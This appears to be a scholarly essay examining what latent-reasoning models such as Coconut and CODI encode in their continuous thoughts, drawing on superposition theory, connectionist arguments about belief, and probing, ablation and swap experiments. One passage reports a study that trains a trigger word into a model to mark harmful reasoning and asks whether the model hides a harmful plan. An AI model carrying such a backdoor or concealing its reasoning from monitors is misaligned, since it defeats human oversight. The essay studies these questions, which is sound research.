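Binding IDs work because "Greg", "nurse", "Laura" and "physicist" each have a hidden state at their own position in the text. A latent thought may have to fit everything into one vector, and then simple tags stop working. Write $g$, $n$, $l$ and $p$ for the four words, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the tags. Adding up the correct pairs gives the same total as adding up the wrong ones:

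$$(g+t_1)+(n+t_1)+(l+t_2)+(p+t_2)=(g+t_1)+(p+t_1)+(l+t_2)+(n+t_2).$$

This is the same problem as with $(3, 4)$. To record which items are paired within one vector, a model would need something more like Smolensky's multiplication, or separate regions of the vector for separate roles. Evidence that text-reading models use binding IDs is therefore not evidence that a single latent thought in Coconut has the structure of a proposition.

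Coconut could avoid the problem by spreading the structure over several positions. The question stays in its context, so the hidden state at "Rex" is still available while it produces latent thoughts. If a latent thought contained "wug" together with Rex's tag, that thought and the hidden state at "Rex" could jointly represent that Rex is a wug. The belief would then be stored across both states, and a probe applied to the latent thought alone would miss part of it.

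Solving the Rex puzzle requires very little structure in a latent thought. Rex is the only individual, so a running list of the kinds he belongs to would be enough, even if it never mentioned him. A puzzle in which Rex is a dax and Max is a gorple would require more, because the model would have to keep track of which conclusion was about whom. Word order matters in the premises, but they remain in the question as ordinary sentences. Coconut's success on ProsQA is therefore compatible with latent thoughts that have hardly any internal structure.

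In a slightly more demanding case, Zhu and colleagues replaced each written multiplication step with a single vector. The vector has to distinguish a digit of 5 with a carry of 1 from a digit of 1 with a carry of 5. Features like "carry is 1" would be enough for this, because there is only one digit and one carry at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that such features fail when there are several claims to keep apart.

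Methods that use many vectors per step can represent sentence structure more easily. Ouali and colleagues could nearly always recover the exact written solution from blocks of eight vectors, so the blocks must have preserved its word order in some form. LOTUS comes closer to a sentence, because its word-by-word targets provide separate parts in a fixed order. Looped models such as Huginn also keep a separate state for every word and update those states on each pass, so they could use binding IDs as an ordinary transformer does. Of these designs, Coconut's has the least room for sentence-like structure and depends most on whether training produces a code like Smolensky's.

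A direct test would use puzzles about who trusts whom instead of puzzles about kinds. During training, Ann would trust other people but nobody would trust her, and in the test the intermediate steps would depend on who trusts Ann. The puzzles would need at least two people in each role, so that a list of names wouldn't be enough to solve them. If Coconut solved them, researchers could try to swap the two roles inside its latent thoughts and check whether the answer changed to match. Changing the signs in the bottom row makes a similar swap in Smolensky's code.

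## Whether one vector can hold several thoughts at once

If a latent thought can encode one claim about Rex, perhaps it can encode several. A model reasoning in writing can write "Rex is a wug" or "Rex is a zug" next, but not both. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut avoids this limit because a single latent thought can represent several possible next steps. Later researchers call this superposition.

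### The evidence for breadth-first search

To study the search, Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch to words after one or two latent thoughts and recorded how likely it was to name each concept first. Their main example is a puzzle about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one latent thought, "lempus" was the most likely concept, at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, although the route to rorpuses goes through grimpuses, not lempuses.

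A greedy search continues only from the most promising step, so it would have followed lempuses. A breadth-first search takes one step along every branch before going further on any of them, so it could reach rorpuses through grimpuses, even though grimpuses had not looked the most promising. Across the test puzzles, the probability was spread over more concepts after one thought than after two. Coconut also judged concepts more accurately when they were near the end of a branch, so Hao and colleagues suggest that it helps to delay a choice until the search is close to the end.

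This evidence is weaker than it seems. A text-reasoning model also gives several words some probability before it writes one, which doesn't show that it is following them all. The question also stays in Coconut's context, so the model could have found "rorpus" at the second thought by going back to the premises, without using the first thought. To establish a breadth-first search, researchers would have to show that the first thought contained the grimpus branch and that the model used that branch to produce the second thought.

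### A search written as a sum

A transformer can search this way in principle, as Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved. (This is a different Zhu from the one who edited multiplication traces.) They treat a puzzle as a set of one-way links, such as the link from "dax" to "wug", and the task is to find which of two candidates can be reached from the starting point. Let $V_c$ be the set of everything reachable in at most $c$ steps, and $u_v$ the embedding of item $v$. In their construction, the latent thought after $c$ steps is

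$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

The embeddings all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The simplest way to arrange this is to give each word its own slot. With the slots in the order Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket, gorple, the thoughts for the Rex puzzle are

$$\begin{aligned} t_0 &= (1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)\\ t_1 &= (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)\\ t_2 &= (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)\\ t_3 &= (0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0). \end{aligned}$$

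The model needs only two layers to get from each thought to the next. The first layer collects the two concepts in each premise at a single position. The second compares the current thought with the concept each premise starts from by taking the dot product of their vectors. For $t_1$, "Every dax is a wug" scores 0.71 and "Every wug is a blicket" scores 0, so the layer adds "wug" to the thought. It adds "zug" in the same way. A final operation removes concepts with small weights and makes the remaining weights equal. To answer, the model compares the weights of the two candidates in $t_3$, where "blicket" has 0.45 and "gorple" has 0.

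This takes at most as many thoughts as there are steps to the most distant reachable concept. With a fixed number of layers, the best known method for written reasoning needs a number of written steps that grows with the square of the number of concepts. Zhu, Hao and colleagues have not proved that written reasoning needs that many and list this as an open problem. The construction also requires each word in the vocabulary to have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. That is easy with a few dozen words, but GPT-2 has far more tokens than numbers per vector, so its directions could at best be nearly at right angles.

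They also trained a two-layer Coconut from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps, giving each concept its own token. It solved nearly all of them. Two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning or answered directly solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. As the theory predicts, the latent thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable concepts than to those of unreachable ones. But at the fourth step, the premise on the solution path received an attention score of 2.23, compared with averages of 0.29 for premises about reachable concepts and 0.12 for those about unreachable ones. By that point, the search looks more like following one path, with a little weight on the alternatives, than weighting all reachable concepts equally.

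The training data showed only one solution per puzzle, so it is not obvious why the model would learn to keep alternatives. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the same researchers explain this with a number, $\mu$, that measures how strongly a thought attends to premises about the concepts it contains. If $\mu$ is close to zero, the model attends to all premises about equally and can't search. If $\mu$ is very large, a concept that two premises lead to will get far more weight than a concept that only one leads to. If their scores are $2\mu$ and $\mu$, softmax gives them weights in the ratio $e^{\mu}$ to 1, which is 2.7 to 1 when $\mu$ is 1 but 148 to 1 when $\mu$ is 5. The researchers prove that in a simplified model, training first raises $\mu$ and then keeps it within a limit, so several branches keep comparable weights. The proof assumes that the first layer is already trained. It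 shows how superposition could arise, but it doesn't establish that superposition does arise in a Coconut built on GPT-2.

### What a mixed state would mean

Suppose a latent thought really is $t_2$, with equal amounts of "wug" and "zug". It could represent the disjunction that Rex is a wug or a zug, the conjunction that Rex is both, or degrees of confidence in each. It could also represent a ranking of what to consider next, which isn't a claim about Rex.

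We can't tell which of these is right from the numbers alone. Suppose a different puzzle said that Max leaves the hall by one of two doors, one to the library and one to the kitchen. An equal mixture of "library" and "kitchen" would then represent that Max is in one room or the other, because nobody can be in both. But in the Rex puzzle, every dax is a wug and every dax is a zug, so Rex is both. Likewise, every step the model could correctly take in ProsQA is true. So in the theory, $t_2$ makes most sense as a conjunction, a running list of what the model has worked out about Rex so far.

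Rex is definitely a dax, a wug and a zug, so the weights in $t_2$ should not be read as probabilities. The squares of the four 0.5s add up to 1, but treating them as probabilities would give each item only a one-in-four chance. Zhu, Hao and colleagues do compare their vectors to superpositions in quantum mechanics, with the answer as a measurement.

The same problem applies to Hao and colleagues' numbers. The premises state that Alex is a lempus, so a model that believed them would be almost certain of it, not 33% confident. It would also be almost certain of the other three kinds, but next-word probabilities add up to 1, so four of them can't all be close to 1. The 0.33 for "lempus" and the 0.87 for "rorpus" therefore measure how useful each concept is as the next step, not degrees of belief about Alex. Hao and colleagues call them an implicit "value function", a term for how promising each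 option in a search is.

The numbers could still reflect the model's confidence about something else. Each training solution takes one route, and a model that can't predict the route does best by dividing its probability among the candidates. So 0.33 might be the model's confidence that the solution goes through lempuses.

A trained latent thought may therefore carry two types of information. The concepts in it would show what the model has worked out, and their weights would show which ones to pursue. Only the concepts could count as beliefs about Rex, and even they are a weak basis for a belief, because a plain sum doesn't record which kinds belong to which individual.

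Questions whose possible answers exclude each other are a better test of uncertainty. Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that Coconut and CODI models answered differently from one run to the next. At each latent step they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and took the smaller one as a superposition score:

$$\mathrm{SS}(t) = \min\big(p_Y(t),\ p_N(t)\big).$$

Li and colleagues score a split between two answers by the smaller share, so 0.95 to 0.05 scores 0.05 and 0.6 to 0.4 scores 0.4. When they measured how well each answer fitted a fixed template, the scores were low from the start, as if the output were already fixed. When they read the latent state with a separate probe prompt, the scores were much higher and dropped only at the last step. They conclude that the hidden states can keep an alternative available after the output has begun to favour one answer.

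That may be right, but a probe that recovered no information would also give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities, which produces the highest possible score. The drop at the end shows that the probe detects something by then, but not that the earlier scores reflect real indecision. Even a genuine 60–40 split would be one state of uncertainty, not a thought that the answer is yes alongside a thought that it is no.

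### Which models show superposition

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports the most direct tests so far. It compares Soft Thinking, Coconut models fine-tuned from existing language models, and small Coconut models trained from scratch. The paper counts a hidden state as a superposition if it encodes a distribution over several possible next words. A ranking of next steps would also meet this definition, so finding a superposition in this sense is not enough to show that a model holds several beliefs.

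The researchers periodically replaced one of Soft Thinking's word mixtures with its most probable word during QwQ-32B's reasoning, then compared the hidden states the two inputs produced. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the middle layers, the logit lens also gave nearly identical predictions for the two inputs, so the model was treating the mixture as a single word.

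One reason is that the inputs were barely mixed. On average, they were about as uncertain as a choice between two words with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%. When a mixture was more even, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than different lines of reasoning.

To test real mixtures, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues averaged the vectors of randomly chosen words with equal weights and fed the results to another model, Pythia-1B. By the last layers, its predictions still concentrated on a few words. This tendency grew steadily during training and was absent in a copy with random weights. They conclude that training a model to predict the next word makes it settle on one word.

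This explains the output better than the reasoning. A text model has to output one word whatever its middle layers represent, so a sharp final prediction doesn't prove that the alternatives were lost earlier. The copy with random weights is also a poor example of a model that holds several alternatives at once, because its predictions would be spread out whatever the input.

On 500 problems from MATH, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% with ordinary words and at most 96.8% with Soft Thinking's usual mixtures. It still scored 94.0% when every mixture gave equal weight to the three most probable words. So the model can work with real mixtures, but they didn't improve its accuracy.

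For Coconut, the researchers removed the latent thoughts from models that had already learned to use them. Hao and colleagues' ablations had instead trained separate models without the thoughts. These are the results on ProsQA, where width is the number of numbers in each hidden state:

| Model | Width | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 768 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
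| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 576 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 768 | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 768 | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 768 | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 768 | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| From scratch, 12 layers, narrow | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

Without their latent thoughts, the fine-tuned models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy, and a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters still scored 100%. Under the logit lens, the fine-tuned GPT-2 favoured "blicket" from the beginning in a puzzle like Rex's, whereas a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning favoured "wug" first and "blicket" only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut had learned a shortcut, finding the answer in a single pass over the question and then copying it from one latent thought to the next.

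The exceptions were 17 of 500 test puzzles, which the fine-tuned GPT-2 got right with its latent thoughts and wrong without them. But in those puzzles, about 70% of the probability assigned to the puzzle's concepts went to concepts that were neither the answer nor a possible next step, so these puzzles don't show an orderly search either.

Another result counts against superposition in models like these. If a latent thought could hold several routes, we might expect training on several correct solutions to each problem to help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which this training didn't help Coconut or CODI.

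The models trained from scratch were different. At intermediate steps of the two-layer model, the next concept on the solution path had the highest probability, but the other possible next steps kept a substantial share. In the Rex puzzle, these would be "wug" and "zug". This is the pattern the theory of superposed search predicts, with unequal weights.

The fall from 94.5% to 13.8% exaggerates how much the latent thoughts contribute. Each puzzle offers two answers, so guessing between them would score about 50%. A score of 13.8% suggests that the model often gave neither answer when its latent thoughts were removed. It had learned to answer after latent thoughts, so removing them gave it an unfamiliar input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues' two-layer model, which never had latent thoughts, is a fairer comparison. It solved about 75% of similar puzzles, which suggests that latent thoughts add about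 20 percentage points.

At full width, latent thoughts still mattered in a twelve-layer model, so extra depth alone did not stop models from using them. But when the researchers read the thoughts on three-step puzzles, only the two- and four-layer models showed step-by-step progress. In the deeper models, the final answer appeared early, so although those models needed their latent thoughts, they may not have used them for a parallel search.

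Width made a bigger difference. With the total size fixed at about 15 million parameters, deeper models had to be narrower, and at twelve layers the benefit of latent thoughts almost disappeared. Two-layer models with only 64 numbers per vector reached just 65%. One reason to expect this, in theory, is that separate concepts need separate directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because these puzzles use only about 40 distinct tokens, and 320 numbers per vector should be plenty.

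Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text biases models towards committing to one word, and that fine-tuning doesn't undo this. But their comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because the small models also had one token for each concept and were trained to name the next concept on the path directly after the corresponding number of thoughts. This training rewards spreading probability over several concepts when the path is unclear. Small models that first learned to write out solutions still showed superposition, so learning to write reasoning in words doesn't rule it out.

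### The argument from overlapping storage

Superposition also raises an older philosophical problem, because beliefs that overlap may not be separate enough to have separate effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism against the existence of beliefs.

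Their argument starts from what they call propositional modularity, the common-sense assumption that beliefs are separate states with their own contents and effects. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief he used, even if he used both.

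Ramsey and colleagues then describe a small network with four hidden units, which they trained to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Almost any weight could affect its judgment of many statements. They trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular part contained the extra fact. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur caused a given answer. They argue that if human memory works this way, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. They don't argue that human memory does work this way.

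This argument concerns overlap in the stored weights, whereas a latent thought that contains both "wug" and "zug" has overlap in an active vector. A network could have thoroughly mixed weights and still produce vectors that each represent only one thing, so applying the argument to latent thoughts extends it beyond its original subject.

Ramsey and colleagues consider some critics' suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activity in a network's hidden units. When their network was given "Dogs have fur", for example, the belief would be the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). They reply that someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern disappears as soon as the network is given something else. This is a good objection for stored beliefs, but it doesn't apply to occurrent ones, such as the belief that Rex is a wug. They also say that a network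 has only one pattern of activity at a time, so it couldn't hold many beliefs this way, but superposition would let one pattern hold several.

Other critics proposed that a stored belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive. That could be a problem for what a language model learned in training, such as the fact that cats are carnivores, but it is much less of a problem for the premises about Rex, which are separate sentences in the prompt. Researchers can delete "Every dax is a zug", keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

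The most important reply for latent thoughts is that a network might encode its contents separately in a way that is hard to see. A computer can scatter a document across its memory and still delete one sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such an encoding in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that one is likely.

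### Separate causes in one vector

A sum of embeddings can be a code of this kind. Suppose "wug" is $(1, 1)$ and "zug" is $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, in which neither word is visible, as in Smolensky's distributed code. But subtracting $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, so we can remove "wug" without changing "zug". Two contents can be spread across the same numbers in a vector and still be separable, provided their directions are at right angles.

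They can also have separate effects. In Zhu, Hao and colleagues' construction, removing "wug" from $t_2$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0)$. "Every wug is a blicket" now scores 0, so "blicket" is missing from the next thought. It would return one thought later, because "dax" is still there and brings "wug" back. Removing "zug" instead does not change when "blicket" appears. In this puzzle, the information that Rex is a wug helps to produce the answer. The vector also holds the information that Rex is a zug, but does not use it to reach the answer.

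Adding the premise "Every zug is a blicket" puts the model in Clouseau's position, because either "wug" or "zug" would be enough to produce "blicket", and both contribute. The construction therefore has the kind of separate causes that common sense requires, even though its contents overlap in one vector. This is a counterexample to any general claim that such overlap rules out separate causes.

The separation is less clean when directions are not quite at right angles. If the vectors for "wug" and "zug" overlap by 0.3, removing "wug" from their sum also reduces the signal for "zug" from 1.3 to 1. With many overlapping concepts, these side effects could add up until researchers could no longer tell which concept they had removed. Whether two contents count as separate causes would then be a matter of degree, and would depend on how many dimensions the model has.

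Ramsey and colleagues also argue that networks storing the same fact need not share any property that could appear in a scientific law, because their weights can be completely different. But Zhu, Hao and colleagues found the same search pattern in models trained from different random starting points. Although the numbers would differ between models, the latent thoughts in each model gave more weight to the concepts reachable so far. This shared property helps predict how the models will continue.

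The experiments don't yet show separate causes in trained models. In the fine-tuned versions of Coconut, removing every latent thought made almost no difference on ProsQA, so a belief inside those thoughts can't have been essential to most of the answers. Ramsey and colleagues described a different problem, in which information has effects but can't be divided into separate beliefs. If the fine-tuned GPT-2 believes that Rex is a wug, the belief is more likely to be in the hidden states the model computes while reading the question.

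In the models trained from scratch, the latent thoughts affect the answer. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all of them at once, so their test can't show whether "wug" and "zug" have separate effects within a single thought. To find out, researchers would have to remove one concept's direction at a time and check whether the answer changes only in puzzles that require that concept.

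## What reading and altering latent thoughts has shown

A fine-tuned Coconut can solve puzzles like Rex's while it reads the question, so these puzzles are poorly suited to studying what its latent thoughts contain. Arithmetic problems are better because their intermediate results are usually numbers that the question doesn't mention, and researchers can check whether a latent thought contains the right number.

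### Numbers in the thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) gave a word problem to a GPT-2 version of Coconut with six latent thoughts. The model had to work out how long Carmen takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The researchers used the logit lens to list the highest-ranked words for each thought. For the first thought, 3 and 10 ranked near the top, and for the second, 30 came first. The third showed nothing useful. For the fourth, 5 and 8 ranked near the top, and for the fifth, 40 came first. In the sixth, 30 appeared again, and the state that the model computed from that thought gave 70, the right answer.

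The lens rarely finds a "+" or a "×" in these thoughts, so anyone who reads this as "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70" is supplying the signs. A decoded 30 also doesn't show what there are 30 of. It could be the minutes Carmen spent on crosswords, the minutes she spent on sudokus, or just a number. Confusing the two amounts wouldn't change the answer here, since their sum is the same either way. If the question were how much longer she spent on sudokus, the model would have to keep track of which amount was which. That information could be elsewhere in the vector, or in the question, which stays in the model's context, but a method that returns single words can't reveal it.

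To go beyond single examples, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It searches the ten highest-ranked words at earlier positions for the numbers used in the last step, then repeats the search for the numbers behind those. For the GPT-2 Coconut, it found a complete correct solution in 65% of the problems the model got right, or 93% if numbers could also come from the question. For three other models (Coconut on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and CODI on both sizes), it found one in 8% to 17% of cases without the question's numbers and 65% to 71% with them. These three models' thoughts mostly contain results without the numbers used to compute them.

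The program found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. When it looked for solutions to other problems, it found at least one out of five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the search was not simply too lenient.

A second test gives better evidence of what a decoded number represents. If Carmen finishes 9 sudokus instead of 8, the 40 in her problem should become 45. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such changes for each step and checked whether the decoded number changed to match. With the GPT-2 Coconut, they could confirm a whole solution this way in 93% of correctly answered problems if at least one of the three changes had to work, and in 67% if all three did. A number that rises by 5 with each extra sudoku carries information about the time spent on sudokus. But the test alters the question rather than the thought itself, so it can't show that the model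 uses the number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. They add that the thoughts may be readable only because both training methods start from written solutions.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model in the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the latent thoughts with pause tokens, which feed nothing back. The lens still revealed correct intermediate results at the pause positions more often than in CODI's thoughts. This is possible because the lens reads the state that the model computes at a position, which depends on the question even if the input there is always the same. The pause-token model also reproduced the pattern on ProsQA that Hao and colleagues took as a sign of breadth-first search. So neither pattern shows that feeding vectors back does anything.

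The order of the results was also less regular than in Carmen's problem. In every model Aswal and colleagues tested, a thought's place in the sequence matched the step it contained much less closely in later steps.

### Decoding whole steps

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, built GPT-2 models that use one vector for each sentence of reasoning. They trained a decoder to turn these vectors into sentences, then froze it and trained the model to produce vectors that the decoder would turn into the correct next step. Their tool SentenceLens also applies the decoder to hidden states in the middle layers. On a question about why a hungry person would go fishing, the decoder turned the hidden state from one middle layer into "The act of catching fish involves physical activity." Several steps later, the model chose "catching fish".

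The decoded sentences were easy to understand, but they didn't always form a good argument. GPT-4o rated them lowest on soundness, and below reasoning that a model had written in words. Soundness matters for finding beliefs because loosely related remarks about fishing don't explain why the model gave its answer.

Hwang and colleagues also ran their models in a mode that turns each vector into its sentence and then turns the sentence back into a vector. In one version, the network that produces the new vector reads only that sentence, so anything else in the original vector is lost. Accuracy on ProsQA was 83.6% in this mode and 86.0% when the model passed its vectors on directly. On GSM8K, the conversion raised accuracy from 29.6% to 38.9%. For arithmetic at least, the sentence kept everything useful in the vector, and going through words apparently removed some errors.

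Ouali and colleagues built FLaRe, which generates a whole block of vectors that a separate decoder can read as a series of equations. In FLaRe's final version, the decoded equations contained every intermediate result of the reference solution, in the right order, on 49% of GSM8K questions. The logit lens achieved this on 39% of questions with CODI and 19% with Coconut, and a model with pauses and no latent thoughts scored 4%. All were Llama models with 1 billion parameters. The scores are not fully comparable. FLaRe has a decoder made for the purpose, but that decoder had to produce every number in full, while the lens only had to find the first token of a long number.

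The same decoder can also write FLaRe's reasoning in English when it reads the question as well. The vectors come from equations such as "4*2=8", without the words around them. If the decoder writes that Lucy earns $8 from each orange tree, it gets Lucy, the dollars and the trees from the question. The vectors therefore contain only part of the claim in the English version.

Probes usually recover much less information than a sentence contains. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a GPT-2 Coconut on stories about social situations, using a trigger word to mark examples with harmful reasoning. With the trigger present, the model still nearly always gave a harmless answer. A probe detected whether the trigger was present with 89% accuracy from the first latent thought, but only 58% from the sixth. Ramjee interprets these results as showing that the model plans something harmful and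 then suppresses the plan. But the prompts the probe had to distinguish differed only in the trigger word, in both training and testing, so it may have detected traces of that word rather than a plan.

### Removing thoughts and overwriting them

Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent thoughts from GPT-2 models after training. In this table, "Mixed stages" means a Coconut model whose training repeatedly returned to other stages at random instead of going through them once in order.

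| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | Without | GSM8K, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On ProsQA, most of the models do as well without their thoughts, which agrees with the results of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. On arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy, falling to 7.7%. This loss exaggerates what the thoughts contribute, because a GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer directly solved 16.8% of the problems. Part of the loss must come from testing Coconut under conditions that were absent from its training. The mixed-stage model did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, solving 39.1% of the problems. It had probably kept the ability to write out its steps in words,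 since written reasoning achieved a similar 41.9%.

Li and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. On GSM8K, this changed about 10% to 20% of the answers in several models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and answers changed less often in models built on stronger base models. Some thoughts mattered more than others, and in several models the middle ones mattered most.

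Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affects later steps. In written reasoning, most of the effect was on the next step. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it tended to go straight from an early thought to the last one. They conclude that latent thoughts have different functions and don't form a simple chain. If so, researchers who look for the third step in the third thought will often not find it there.

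*The Weight of Silence* complicates any result that depends on replacing latent thoughts with zeros. The study trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves, with four latent thoughts in place of the first two of five written sections. Before and after reinforcement learning, it replaced the four latent thoughts with other content and counted the model's legal moves in 100 chess positions.

| What fills the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
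|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, the average of many thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size as the average | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Random vectors did no harm, even though they contain nothing about the board, while zeros were disastrous, probably because the model had never received a vector of zeros and handled it badly. A change of answer after zeroing may therefore show only that the input was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues may have overestimated how much the content of a thought matters. They could also have missed some dependence, because the other five thoughts could have made up for the lost one.

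The chess study concludes that latent reasoning improved the model's weights during training and that the thoughts themselves are not a scratchpad. A rerun with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning also found no effect from the fixed vector or the random ones. But the share of legal moves is a crude measure, because a thought could change which legal move the model chooses without changing the share. The model also still wrote three sections of explanation before each move, which could have made up for anything missing from the thoughts. Its moves matched a chess engine's first choice only about 10% of the time, roughly what random legal moves would achieve, so the model may have done little reasoning about the position for the thoughts to contain.

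### Swapping thoughts between questions

Removing a thought tests whether the model needs it. A better test of whether the model uses it is to replace it with a thought that points to a different answer. Ouali and colleagues did this with 824 pairs of arithmetic questions that differ in one number. For example, if Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, he will be 21 in three years. If Ann is 8, he will be 19. They ran a model on the second version and used its latent thoughts to replace those from the first. If the model then answers 19, the answer came from the thoughts, and if it answers 21, it came from the question.

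| Model (all Llama, 1 billion parameters) | Answer follows the thoughts, all pairs | Pairs where the model solves both questions unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, before its last training stage | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, final version | 37.3% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% |

The right-hand column is fairer to latent models, because a model that can't solve the second question has no correct thoughts about it to pass on. By that measure, FLaRe usually relies on its thoughts, CODI does about two thirds of the time, and Coconut seldom does.

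FLaRe's accuracy also depends on what its thoughts contain. Before the last training stage, it solved 55.3% of GSM8K questions with its own thoughts, 47.4% with an average thought and 40.6% with none. With the thoughts from an unrelated question, it solved 5.9%, far fewer than with no thoughts, even though the correct question was still in its input. This contrasts with the chess result, where an average thought worked as well as the real ones.

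Ouali and colleagues then compared what they could read in the swapped thoughts with the model's answers. They used only pairs in which the changed number alters an intermediate result.

| Model | The thoughts show the second question's values | The answer follows the thoughts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, final version | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

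CODI uses its thoughts more than Coconut does, but judging the two models by readability alone would suggest the opposite. The right numbers are often readable in Coconut's thoughts but rarely affect the answer, while CODI's thoughts often determine the answer when the lens can't find the numbers in them.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports a similar swap, mainly in Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the latent thoughts with those from another question changed only 2.5% of the answers, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. Removing all the latent thoughts changed 10.7%. The paper nevertheless describes the swap as a transfer of reasoning plans, because 48.3% of the shifts were towards the other question's answer. Chance would produce about the same percentage, and the shifts were tiny, so the result is better evidence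 that these models mostly did not use the swapped-in thoughts.

The same study changed more answers, 21.5% and 24.1%, by nudging an early thought in a direction chosen to raise the probability of a particular answer. It concludes from this that early thoughts are hubs that control the reasoning. But because the researchers chose the direction for its effect on the answer, the edits show that a vector at this position can change the model's output, not that the model's own, unedited thought contained a step of reasoning.

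On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues enlarged the few directions in Coconut's thoughts to which its output was most sensitive. With enough enlargement, its answers changed more often than when random directions were enlarged, even though removing the sensitive directions made no difference. They conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree, which is a fair correction to calling a thought simply used or bypassed. But they enlarged the directions by up to a hundredfold, far beyond anything the model produces by itself. When Coconut runs normally, its thoughts on ProsQA have almost no effect.

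### Why the studies disagree

The results depend a good deal on the task. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues put a model's thoughts about one question into its run on another, and this did nothing to restore the first question's answer. On arithmetic, with the same GPT-2 and training methods, replacing all the thoughts together brought Coconut's and CODI's output closer to the first question's answer than any other replacement did. Model size can't explain this difference, but training data could explain some of it, because each model was trained on only one of the tasks.

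This arithmetic result seems to conflict with the 7.3% that Ouali and colleagues measured for Coconut. But one measure compares the probabilities of possible outputs, while the other counts final answers. The models also differ in how much latent thoughts help them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, a GPT-2 Coconut scored 33.1% on GSM8K, compared with 16.8% for a model that answered directly. For the Llama version, which Ouali and colleagues tested, the scores were 35.7% and 30.1%. If latent thoughts add less than six points, most answers can't depend on them. Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3% for Coconut on the same Llama model, so a better-trained copy might rely on its thoughts more.

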